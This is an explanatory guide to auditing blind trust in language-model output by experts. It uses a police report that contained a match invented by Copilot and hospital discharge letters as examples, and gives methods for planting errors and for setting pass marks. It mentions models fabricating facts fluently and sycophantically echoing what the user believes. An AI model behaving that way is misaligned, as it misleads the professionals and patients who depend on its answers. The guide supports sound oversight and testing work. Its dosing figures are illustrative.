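# Auditing whether experts accept language model answers without checking them

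## What blind trust is and why experts are tested for it

Blind trust in an AI system means accepting its answer without checking it, when the task called for a check and the person could have made one. The systems covered here are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot that generate text in reply to a written request. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and police officers now use this text in their work, and some of it is false. Employers, and in some fields the law, depend on these professionals to notice the errors. Researchers and auditors test whether they do, usually by giving them answers with known mistakes and recording what they do next.

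A case from English policing shows the kind of failure these tests are meant to find. On 24 October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a written report on a coming football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events. The report listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, as a list of past fixtures would have shown. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee in the force said the statement came from a Copilot search. The officer who prepared the report had approval from the most senior level of the force, and some of the material had never passed through the force's own intelligence structure. An MP presenting the findings of the Commons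 Home Affairs Committee called it extraordinary that the force had not cross-checked its information with other sources (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The invented match seems to have had a limited effect. The group had already advised Aston Villa on 16 October to admit no away fans, eight days before the report, and the police briefings behind that advice did not mention West Ham. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only this one to Copilot. He attributes the slant of the force's assessments partly to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The case shows that one wrong answer went into a report unchecked, but not how often officers check what Copilot gives them, or how many correct statements went into other reports unchecked.

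### An attitude, an act and a missing check

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of what others will do. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is acting on a system's answer, as when a doctor prescribes the dose it gives or a programmer merges its code. Trust only partly explains reliance, because people also rely on a system to save time or to get through a heavy workload. A solicitor who thinks poorly of a model may still paste its paragraph into a letter when short of time.

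Over-reliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegating a task that should have stayed with a person, but the narrower sense is easier to score. Some researchers narrow it further, to cases where the person would have chosen better alone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites both this version and the one that counts any accepted wrong answer. The two give different results on very hard tasks, where an expert working alone might have made the same mistake. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong.

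Blind trust means accepting an answer without checking it when the task called for a check and the person could have made one. The term describes behavior, and it applies whether or not the answer is right. Relying on a spreadsheet's sum is not blind trust, because the task doesn't call for adding the numbers again by hand. A ward doctor who accepts an answer without having the trial data or the hour needed to read them isn't showing blind trust either, because the doctor could not have made the check.

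Suppose a doctor asks a model for the dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, and accepts the answer. There are four possibilities:

| | The dose is right | The dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She looks it up first** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance, but not blind: she checked and missed the error, perhaps by reading the wrong line of the drug reference |
| **She signs without looking** | Blind trust, but no over-reliance | Blind trust and over-reliance together |

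A careful doctor who misses an error may need a clearer reference or more time, and a warning to be careful would do little to help her. If a doctor signs a correct dose without reading it, any test that scores only the outcome will count this as appropriate reliance, even though she would have signed a wrong dose just as readily. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to most existing measures, which they say cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

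Their own experiment observed the process directly. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chat system built on GPT-4, with plausible misinformation planted in its answers. Participants ranked items for survival in an emergency, summarised an article and planned a trip, while software logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Those who let little of the misinformation through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who let a lot through skipped that reading and copied whole sections. But some of the second group hesitated over a false claim, asked the model a follow-up question about it and then accepted it anyway.

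That last group is hard to classify because they had doubts and acted on them, but only by asking the same model another question. That is at best a weak check, and an auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count it as one. The participants were also mostly young (22 on average) and not experts in the tasks, and Liu and colleagues had set the time limits so that people would need the model's help to finish. The behaviour patterns are correlations from that setting. They suggest what to log in an audit of surgeons or tax lawyers, but are little evidence of how those experts behave.

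### Two kinds of error

One likely cause of blind trust is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output, as when a model recommends an unsuitable antibiotic and the doctor prescribes it. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system failed to raise it and they had stopped looking. For example, a model leaves a penicillin allergy out of its summary of a patient's record, and the doctor misses the allergy because they never go back to the record.

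Rates of omission and commission errors do not rise and fall together. One aviation study found an omission error rate of 55% and no commission errors, while two others found commission errors more common. With language models, omissions are probably harder to catch, since a smooth summary can leave out an allergy without any visible gap. Auditors who plant only false statements can't measure how often experts miss omissions.

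Automation bias is only one possible explanation for any particular mistake. A doctor might sign the same wrong dose because they were hurried, lacked the knowledge or deferred to the machine.

### Where the tests come from

Most of the experiments developed from research on how people take advice from one another. In the judge-advisor framework, one person, the judge, has sole authority over a decision, and another, the advisor, offers an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. The researcher records what the judge does with the advice. The standard experiment on reliance on AI uses the same setup with a computer program as the advisor.

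The simplest measure is agreement, meaning whether the judge's final answer matches the advice. But agreement can't distinguish a radiologist who deferred to the advice from one who would have called the scan malignant anyway. Many experimenters therefore record the judge's own answer first, then show the advice and ask for a final decision. They count how often people switch or, when the answer is a number, measure how far it moves towards the advice.

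In this literature, people tend to give too little weight to advice that differs from their own view, but rely on advice too heavily when the task is hard. It therefore does not predict that experts will accept everything they are told. An experienced lawyer might be too slow to accept a model's answer about a routine contract, but too quick to accept one about an obscure point of tax law, where the model may well be weak too.

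Engineers and psychologists worried about automation for decades before chatbots existed. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the field much of its vocabulary. They called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse", and treated the two as opposite failures. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described an "algorithm aversion" that leads people to ignore accurate recommendations, while studies of aviation repeatedly found inattention among trained people. In a 1998 study, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots did, yet both groups grew complacent. Experts are tested because expertise helps people catch failures but doesn't prevent complacency.

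According to Ibrahim and colleagues, experiments on AI advice became more common from around 2020, but most used systems that output a single label. They found that the few experiments on language models mostly asked people to judge whether a statement was true or false. They argue that the older measures fail when a system writes prose and holds a conversation.

### Why language models are harder to study

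If a program reads a scan and outputs "malignant", the radiologist agrees or disagrees, a biopsy shows who was right, and the researcher can score the case in a second. A page of advice is much harder to score, because experts can seldom simply agree or disagree with all of it and there is seldom a decisive test like a biopsy.

A language model can present a fabrication as fluently and confidently as a fact, complete with citations and headings, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users mistake this polish for reliability. The wrong answers in a test need the same polish, because an expert who rejects a clumsily written one may have noticed only the poor writing.

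Answers can also be partly correct. A draft discharge letter may have the right diagnosis and drug but the wrong interval between doses. A doctor who corrects only the drug's brand name might look diligent, but has still accepted the error that matters. Ibrahim and colleagues add the case of a user who finds the model's argument convincing but doesn't follow its recommendation, which makes it unclear whether she relied on the model. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, sentence by sentence if necessary. An auditor using this measure would still have to know which sentence was dangerous.

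Long conversations are the biggest problem for the judge-advisor design, which needs to separate what the judge thought from what the advisor contributed. Over twenty exchanges, the expert may not make her decision at any single point. An early suggestion from the model shapes her next question, and the wording of that question shapes the next reply. Models also tend to agree with what the user seems to believe (sycophancy), so an expert can mistake a better-worded version of her own hunch for confirmation.

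Ibrahim and colleagues think blind trust will remain a problem as models improve, because a more capable system's remaining errors are more convincing and so harder to detect. Older work on automation also suggests that people pay less attention after a system has been reliable for a long time. But fewer errors also mean fewer chances of harm, and which effect is larger in a given hospital or law firm has to be measured.

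### Why counting incidents and asking people are not enough

The most visible evidence comes from incidents, such as the West Midlands report and court filings that cite invented cases. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count such incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They had three language models read the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents, and labelled an incident as over-reliance only if all three agreed. That gave 147 incidents, or 11%. The count covers every sort of AI. It roughly matches the bottom right cell of the table above, "unchecked and wrong", because they defined over-reliance by a lack of adequate verification or supervision.

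The labels are rough. One of the researchers coded a sample of 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes and agreed with them on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.528. (The paper describes the sample as half flagged and half unflagged but also reports that the models had flagged 37% of it, which is inconsistent.) Better labels would not solve the larger problem, which is that people report incidents because something went wrong. Nobody files a report when a doctor signs a correct answer unread or catches a wrong one, so the rate of blind trust can't be calculated from these reports.

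Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures, while auditing measures performance against a standard set in advance. A red team might show a few pharmacists thirty versions of a wrong drug dose and find that most of them accept it when it comes with a made-up guideline reference. This is useful to know, but because the team was searching for a version that worked, its success rate doesn't estimate how often experts accept wrong answers in ordinary work. An audit specifies the experts, the cases and the share of errors that should be caught. It can measure how often experts catch errors, but only for the kinds of error it includes, and red-teaming is a good source of ideas about what to include.

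The pharmacists are tested because a questionnaire, though far cheaper, would only measure their attitude to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues, quoting earlier work, insist that over-reliance is not a "feeling nor an attitude, but the actual action conducted". People are also unreliable at reporting their own behaviour. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would never respond to such an alert that way. Organisations can be wrong about their own behaviour too. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that the chief constable told MPs his force did not use AI, then later had to apologise and attribute an error about a West Ham match to Copilot. Ibrahim and colleagues do accept self-reports as a supplement to records of what people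 did. For example, comparing a pharmacist's confidence rating with a log of the sources she opened can show that she was sure of a dose she had never looked up.

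## Setting the audit question and the standard for passing

A hospital or law firm that uses a language model may say that a human reviews every output as a safeguard. An auditor can't test that claim as it stands, because it is true both of a doctor who compares each drug with the patient's record and of one who just opens each draft and clicks "approve". Before writing any wrong answers for the test, the auditor has to make the claim specific enough that the results could prove it false.

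A hospital might use a model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and which drugs to continue. Its policy might require a ward doctor to review every letter.

### People, task, version and errors

The auditor first decides whose behaviour the result should describe. If junior doctors sign most of the letters at the end of long shifts, the hospital would learn very little from testing six consultants who volunteered on a quiet afternoon. The test task should also match the real one, because doctors deciding whether a letter is safe to send will read it differently from doctors commenting on its style.

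The auditor also has to define what counts as a check. Opening the drug chart would count, but asking the same model whether it is sure, as some participants did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, probably shouldn't. A model's agreement with itself is not independent evidence that it is right. In *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight different configurations. All eight gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had given a different one, although the coders may have been wrong about some of these.

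The same experiment shows why the auditor should keep the version of the tool constant. The configurations differed in details like whether the instructions included examples and whether the model reasoned before answering. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. When Yorke ran one configuration five times with the same settings, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. A hospital that rewords its instructions to the model could therefore get as many errors as before, but in different letters. The auditor should record the dated version of the model, its instructions and its settings, and keep a copy of every draft that the doctors see.

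The auditor should score serious and minor errors separately. If a wrong dose of a blood thinner, which can kill, counts the same as a misspelt ward name, a doctor could score well by correcting every spelling mistake while missing every wrong dose. Clinicians who aren't taking the test should sort the errors by severity beforehand, with a separate class for omissions such as a missing allergy.

### A verdict on a person, a team or the workflow

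Judging each doctor separately takes many test cases per doctor and gives doctors a reason to treat the audit as an exam. If the hospital only needs to decide whether to change the training, it can judge the team as a whole, which takes fewer cases from each doctor. Neither result measures how many wrong letters reach patients, because a pharmacist may check the letters after the doctor signs them, or software may decide which letters a doctor sees.

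Software that chooses which outputs reviewers see can let errors through even when the reviewers are good. Yorke tested a rule that would send an output to a human whenever the model's confidence score fell below 0.99. Under the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and 83.6% of the unflagged outputs were correct. When the model was made to reason step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the unflagged outputs were correct. Part of this difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since the software may have read the score in the second configuration before the model reached its answer. Even so, reviewers in that configuration would see almost none of the errors, and an auditor who tested only the reviewers might pass them all and miss the unflagged errors.

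The verdicts on the doctors and the workflow can also conflict. If the pharmacist catches most of the errors the doctors miss, the workflow passes even though the doctors fail. The hospital should know both results because the pharmacist may not always be there.

### The pass mark

With these decisions made, the hospital's policy could become:

> Junior ward doctors use the patient's record and spend no more than six minutes on each letter. Before signing, they correct at least 90% of the drafts that contain a serious medication error, and they change a correct drug or dose in no more than 5% of sound drafts.

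The numbers are only illustrative, but the time limit keeps doctors from spending half an hour on each letter and catching errors they would never catch on the ward. The limit on wrong changes keeps a doctor from passing by rejecting everything.

The hospital can work out the catch rate it needs from the harm it is willing to tolerate. If it sends N letters a week, the model makes a serious error in a share p of them, and the doctors catch a share c of those errors, N × p × (1 − c) faulty letters go out each week. With 500 letters and an error rate of 2%, the model produces ten faulty drafts, and doctors who catch 90% of them let one through. To let through no more than T a week, the doctors need a catch rate of at least 1 − T/(N × p).

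If a better model made serious errors in only 0.5% of letters, it would produce 2.5 faulty drafts a week, and a catch rate of 60% would meet the same target. Some researchers argue that the right amount of scrutiny depends on how accurate the model is compared with the expert. But the hospital would need to measure p on its own letters. The doctors may also catch fewer errors on the ward than in a test, because errors on the ward are rarer and unexpected, so the pass mark should include a margin.

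The auditor should set the audit question and the standard for passing before seeing any results. Someone who has already seen a catch rate of 78% can easily find reasons why 75% was always good enough. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) similarly warn that when an audit justifies an oversight arrangement afterwards, the organisation can defend any form of oversight as the best possible one.

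An audit of reviewers needs a reference answer that doesn't depend on their judgement. Yorke describes a UK government testing framework whose example threshold is that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This may be a reasonable way to assess a model if the reviewers are careful. But the score doesn't measure whether they checked the outputs, since reviewers who approved everything unread would give the model 100%.

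### Could the reviewer have caught the error?

Doctors can miss an error for reasons unrelated to trust. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in charge but cannot in practice judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or an incentive to object. The paper is a perspective article and does not estimate how common this is.

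An auditor can examine four of these conditions before testing anyone:

| Condition | What to examine | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | The reviewer's workload, compared with how long a proper check takes | A doctor has two hours for 40 letters, or three minutes each, and a check takes six |
| **Evidence** | Whether the reviewer can open the original records | The doctor sees the model's summary but has no access to the drug chart |
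| **Competence** | Whether similar experts can find the error when they look for it | A doctor new to the ward doesn't know the safe dose for failing kidneys, or where to look it up |
| **Authority** | Whether the reviewer can reject an output, and what happens to those who do | The doctor needs a manager's signature to send a draft back |

If the doctors have three minutes for a check that takes six, a low catch rate is not evidence of blind trust. The hospital may still want to run the test, because patients are at risk whatever the cause, but the remedy would be more staff or fewer letters.

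Kasneci and Kasneci suggest monitoring the average review time per case, how often reviewers override or escalate a recommendation, and how many deliberately inserted errors they detect. The first two are easy to collect but hard to interpret alone. If doctors override 1% of drafts, the model may be very good or the doctors may have stopped reading. Planting errors in daily work can help distinguish these two explanations, but it also carries risks.

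### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human review of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It may well not cover a solicitor's use of a general chatbot to draft letters. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

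According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. Two other requirements bear directly on blind trust. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. All these requirements must be applied in proportion to the risk and the context.

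None of these provisions sets the share of errors a reviewer must catch. A doctor could read a warning about automation bias, have an override button and still sign wrong doses. The hospital's lawyer could argue that the provider had met both requirements. A critic could reply that the article requires *effective* oversight, which a reviewer who misses most serious errors isn't providing. A failed test would be strong evidence for the critic, but Article 14 sets no threshold for effectiveness. Its most specific rule is that two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt.

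In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the emphasis on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness. In the discharge-letter case, the provider controls the warning on the screen, but the hospital controls the workload. Yorke notes that deployers also have duties under Article 26(2), which requires them to give overseers competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the list in the table, although time is missing unless "support" includes it.

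These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A milder duty already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026) from the law blog Data Protection Report. Before the amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

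The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. A draft standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026. The contents list of the edition from DIN, the German standards body, titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses headed "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Some form of testing may therefore become part of the usual route to compliance. The heading is not enough to tell whether providers would have to show people wrong answers, and the standards committee can still change the draft after the public consultation, which DIN scheduled to end on 7 October 2026.

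### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14, which can be combined in many ways. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had suitable training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers use the system for a set period, and the auditor measures whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override those outputs correctly.

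Checklists are cheap and organisations already know how to use them, but an organisation can tick every box without anyone catching an error. Langer and colleagues add that nobody can write a complete list, since it could always include another requirement about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. An empirical test measures the behaviour itself, but people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction must design it and interpret the results. One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion, and results from credit scoring may not apply to a hospital. The organisation may also have to repeat the test when the software or the staff change, and nobody has established how often.

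Their position paper has no data on what either method costs or how many failures it finds. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger seems too weak for blind trust, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether doctors notice a bad dose. The checklist is better suited to the conditions in the table, since an auditor can confirm from a rota and a login screen that doctors have the time and the records they need. The empirical test should check whether doctors use them, at least where a missed error could seriously harm someone.

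Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to each organisation. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance, but it sets no common values. The UK testing framework comes closest to an audit of blind trust, because it recommends testing whether non-technical users can identify hallucinations, which are plausible statements the model has made up. Yorke's findings do not show what is required by financial regulators, health regulators outside the sample or NIST, the US standards institute. A hospital that follows the UK and EU documents would still have to choose its own catch rate and be ready to defend it.

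## Writing wrong answers that a careful expert could catch

To find out whether its doctors correct 90% of the drafts that contain a serious medication error, the hospital needs a set of such drafts. The auditor usually has to make them by putting a known mistake (a planted error) into a correct answer. Signing one of these drafts is evidence of blind trust only if a doctor who checked it would have found the mistake. Most of the work of writing a test case, or probe, goes into making sure of that.

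The procedure has seven steps:

1. Establish the reference answer without the model.
2. Get a real answer from the model and verify it.
3. Change one thing in it.
4. Keep the style and length the same.
5. Confirm that the change alters what the expert should do.
6. Have unaided experts look for the error.
7. Mix the wrong answers with sound ones.

### A probe about kidney function

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is going home with a blood clot in a leg vein. She weighs 60 kg, and her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 1.5 mg/dL. Her doctors want her to inject enoxaparin, a blood thinner, until her warfarin tablets take effect. The model drafts the dose, and a pharmacist reviews it.

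The auditor works out the right dose before asking the model anything. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys work, from a patient's age, weight, sex and creatinine. For women it includes a factor of 0.85:

> (140 − 80) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.5) = 28.3 mL/min

The drug's US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), recommends 1 mg per kg of body weight every 12 hours for patients treated at home, but only once a day if their clearance is below 30 mL/min. The reference answer is therefore 60 mg once a day.

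A pharmacist could still dispute this on two grounds. First, many laboratories print an estimate of kidney function beside the creatinine result, and one common formula (CKD-EPI, 2021) gives about 35 for this woman, which seems to put her above the threshold. The case should state that the hospital doses enoxaparin by Cockcroft-Gault. Second, some pharmacists use an ideal weight calculated from height instead of the actual weight. The auditor can make her 168 cm tall so that the two weights are almost equal.

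The reference answer also has to be independent of the model. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to judge an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after planting wrong ones in place of some of the ratings. The researcher who decided the correct ratings had read the AI's commentary first, so a persuasive AI mistake could have ended up in the answer key. Dong and colleagues so repeated the analysis with four answer keys based only on the human ratings. The result barely changed, and under every key the raters agreed less with a planted rating than with a sound one about 77% of the time.

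Next, the auditor puts the case to the hospital's own model, with its usual instructions, and verifies every statement in the reply. Suppose the sound answer is:

> Creatinine clearance (Cockcroft-Gault) = (140 − 80) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.5) = 28.3 mL/min. This is below 30 mL/min, so the enoxaparin dose is 60 mg subcutaneously once daily.

The planted version drops the factor for women:

> Creatinine clearance (Cockcroft-Gault): (140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 33.3 mL/min. This is above 30 mL/min, so give enoxaparin 60 mg subcutaneously every 12 hours.

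The texts differ in four places because one mistake, the missing factor, also changes the clearance, the comparison with 30 and the dose, as it would if the model had made the mistake itself. If the auditor changed only the dose, the answer would pair a clearance of 28.3 with a twice-daily injection, and a pharmacist who knew the threshold could spot the contradiction without checking anything.

The two versions have the same layout and tone and almost the same length, because wording and stated confidence can also affect what experts accept. Edits often leave traces. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged 50 contradictions that a language model had written into research papers. They said 34% did not flow from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. An auditor can show both versions of each probe to people with no medical training and ask which one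 was edited. If they are right much more than half the time, the edit needs rewriting.

The planted version doubles the woman's daily dose from 60 to 120 mg, which raises her risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist can catch the error in a minute or two by entering the woman's details into a clearance calculator, or by noticing that the formula is missing the factor for women. Either way, the pharmacist gets a clearance of 28.3, for which the label specifies the once-daily dose.

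The same mistake would make a useless probe with other numbers. Dropping the 0.85 moves a patient across the threshold only if her true clearance is between 25.5 (0.85 × 30) and 30 mL/min. With a creatinine of 1.0, her clearance would be 42.5 and the planted figure 50. Both call for the full dose, so letting the error through would do no harm, and a pharmacist might notice it and decide that it didn't matter. If the case left out the patient's sex, nobody could tell that a factor was missing. If the auditor wrote 333 mL/min, most pharmacists would see at a glance that the figure was too high for a woman of 80.

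Even the good version has a weakness, because 28.3 is close to 30. A cautious pharmacist might overlook the missing factor and still choose the lower dose. The auditor should therefore record what the pharmacist does with the calculation as well as which dose she approves.

### Unaided experts and sound answers

Before the test, the auditor gives the probe to pharmacists who won't take the test. They have the same records, reference books and time as the pharmacists being tested, but no AI, and they know that the answer may contain an error.

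If experts can't find an error even when they check, a low catch rate measures the error's difficulty rather than how often they check. In one video from Dong and colleagues' experiment, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it without the AI, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. If the researchers had planted this mistake, a catch rate of zero would have reflected the raters' knowledge of biology. The researchers excluded eight of their original 34 planted errors because catching them required knowledge from outside the video or because the experts had no clear consensus on them.

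Even experts who are looking for an error miss many. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, slightly more than half of which have one planted error. For most of the texts, annotators with medical backgrounds took questions from medical exams and wrote either the right or a wrong answer into the patient's story. In 244 real hospital notes, medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one. Each of these errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so that a reader had something to check it against, and the students had to justify it in writing.

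Two doctors then searched 569 of the texts without knowing which ones had errors. One was right about whether a text had an error in 80% of cases, and the other in 72%. Always answering "yes" would have been right about half the time. When they also had to identify the sentence with the error, both were right in about two-thirds of cases. If a hospital put these errors into its drafts and its doctors missed a third of them, the hospital couldn't conclude that the doctors had trusted the model.

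Ideally, every pharmacist who searches for the error finds it, so that difficulty can't explain a miss in the test. But if people notice the error without searching, catching it doesn't show that they checked the answer. To rule this out, the auditor can show the draft to a second small group for 20 seconds, which is too short to do a calculation. Nearly all of those who search should find the error, and few of those who skim.

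Small panels give only rough estimates. If ten out of ten pharmacists find the error, the share of all pharmacists who would find it could still be as low as 74%, since at that rate a panel of ten would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. To be similarly confident that the share is above 90%, the hospital's pass mark, an auditor would need about 30 out of 30 pharmacists to find the error. An auditor with fewer pharmacists can pool the results for several probes of the same kind, but will learn less about each one.

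The size of the planted errors also affects how many raters catch. Dong and colleagues planted ratings that differed from the AI's original by two, three or four points on a five-point scale, and the raters caught 29%, 41% and 55% of them respectively. The catch rate would have been almost twice as high with only the largest errors as with only the smallest.

The last step is to mix in sound answers, which the auditor must verify as carefully as the wrong ones. If every draft were wrong, the pharmacists would soon learn to reject them all. No pharmacist should see both versions of a probe, because comparing them would reveal the error. Half can get the sound version and half the version with the planted error, and the groups can swap for the next case. Dong and colleagues' raters caught 44% of the planted errors overall, but they may have caught a few of those by chance, since they also disagreed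 with 10% of the AI's sound ratings.

The proportion of wrong answers varies widely between experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography test in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan for a trial in Lahore, calls for errors in three of six cases. Both rates are far above the 2% in the hospital example.

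### Kinds of error

A set of probes should include several kinds of error, because each kind calls for a different check. The woman's discharge letter could contain any of these:

| Kind of error | Example | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong fact** | The letter gives the enoxaparin threshold as 20 mL/min | Looking up the label |
| **Wrong calculation** | The formula lacks the factor of 0.85 | Redoing the calculation |
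| **Misread source** | The letter cites a ward guideline for the dose, but the passage is about a different condition | Opening the guideline and reading the passage |
| **Missing warning** | The letter leaves out her penicillin allergy | Comparing the letter with her whole record |
| **Valid steps from a false premise** | The model uses last month's creatinine of 1.2, and the correct formula gives 35.4 mL/min | Comparing each number in the calculation with the latest results |

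The false premise leads to the same doubled dose as the missing factor but is harder to catch, because a pharmacist who redoes the calculation with the numbers in the letter will also get 35.4 and may feel reassured. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give a similar example from business records. Somebody asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, and the model counts the rows that name the state in the location column. It finds two, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The example is illustrative, but they consider this the typical failure of such systems, because the model seldom invents a number and more often does correct arithmetic on the wrong column or definition.

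An expert can catch some errors without consulting an outside source. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one edit added "(p = 0.08)" to a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline". A trained reader can reject this immediately, because researchers conventionally call a result significant only if p is below 0.05. Another edit changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times near the start of a paper, so the reader had to compare it with the results later in the paper to catch the error.

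Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Several AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), AI reviewers caught 40% to 50% of factual errors but at most 18% of errors that depended on context. Neither study tested people, who may find different errors difficult to catch. But both give reason to expect that a test containing only factual errors would overestimate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

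The auditor should rate the severity of each error separately from how hard it is to find. An expert may be able to catch a fatal dose with one lookup but have to search through old correspondence to catch a wrong appointment date. The expert must also be able to find the error within the six minutes allowed for each letter.

Labels such as "subtle" and "blatant" are useful mainly for comparing errors of the same kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in research papers at graded levels of severity, and most AI reviewers caught more errors as they became more blatant. But GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one kind of error and 80% of another. An overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors, and the auditor should report the rate for each kind separately.

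### Planted errors and the model's own

An auditor could instead collect errors that the model has made itself, but this is slow. If 2% of letters contain a serious error, somebody has to check about 2,500 letters by hand to find 50 errors, or about 10,000 if only 0.5% do. The collection would also lack the errors that the checkers missed, which are probably the hardest to catch. With planted errors, the auditor knows where each mistake is, can choose how serious it is and has a correct version for comparison.

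The argument for using the model's own errors is that experts will meet these in their work, and planted ones may be easier to catch. All the AI review systems in *Beyond Imitation* did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. The choice of what to plant also matters. Venkat and Anjali tested a set of automatic checks by taking right answers to database questions and planting the failure that each check was built to catch. On answers that the model had produced itself, the overall score based partly on these checks ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who plants only the errors covered in last month's staff training would likewise learn little about how doctors handle other errors.

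But planted errors can also be harder to diagnose than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data systems with real ones, and the two sets had no family of fault in common. GPT-5 identified the cause of 70% of the real faults but only 43% of the planted ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, although there were only ten real incidents. All of these results come from software checking software, and they differ on whether planted or real errors are easier to catch. An auditor therefore can't estimate the catch rate for real errors by subtracting a standard amount from the rate for planted ones. It is better to test some of each and report the results separately.

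The model's own errors are also good templates. The auditor can collect real mistakes from past drafts, sort them by kind and recreate each one in a new case, knowing where the error is and keeping a correct version of the same answer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check that artificial errors resemble real ones. The researchers took 100 pieces of reasoning in which a model had made a multiplication error, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each one went wrong. Nearly all the real errors appeared among the artificial ones.

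A hospital can do a cruder version by hand, by listing the errors in a few hundred drafts and marking which kinds its probes cover. If the model's drafts never omit the factor for women but often use an old creatinine result, the auditor should use the false-premise version of the kidney probe.

### The known-good, known-bad protocol

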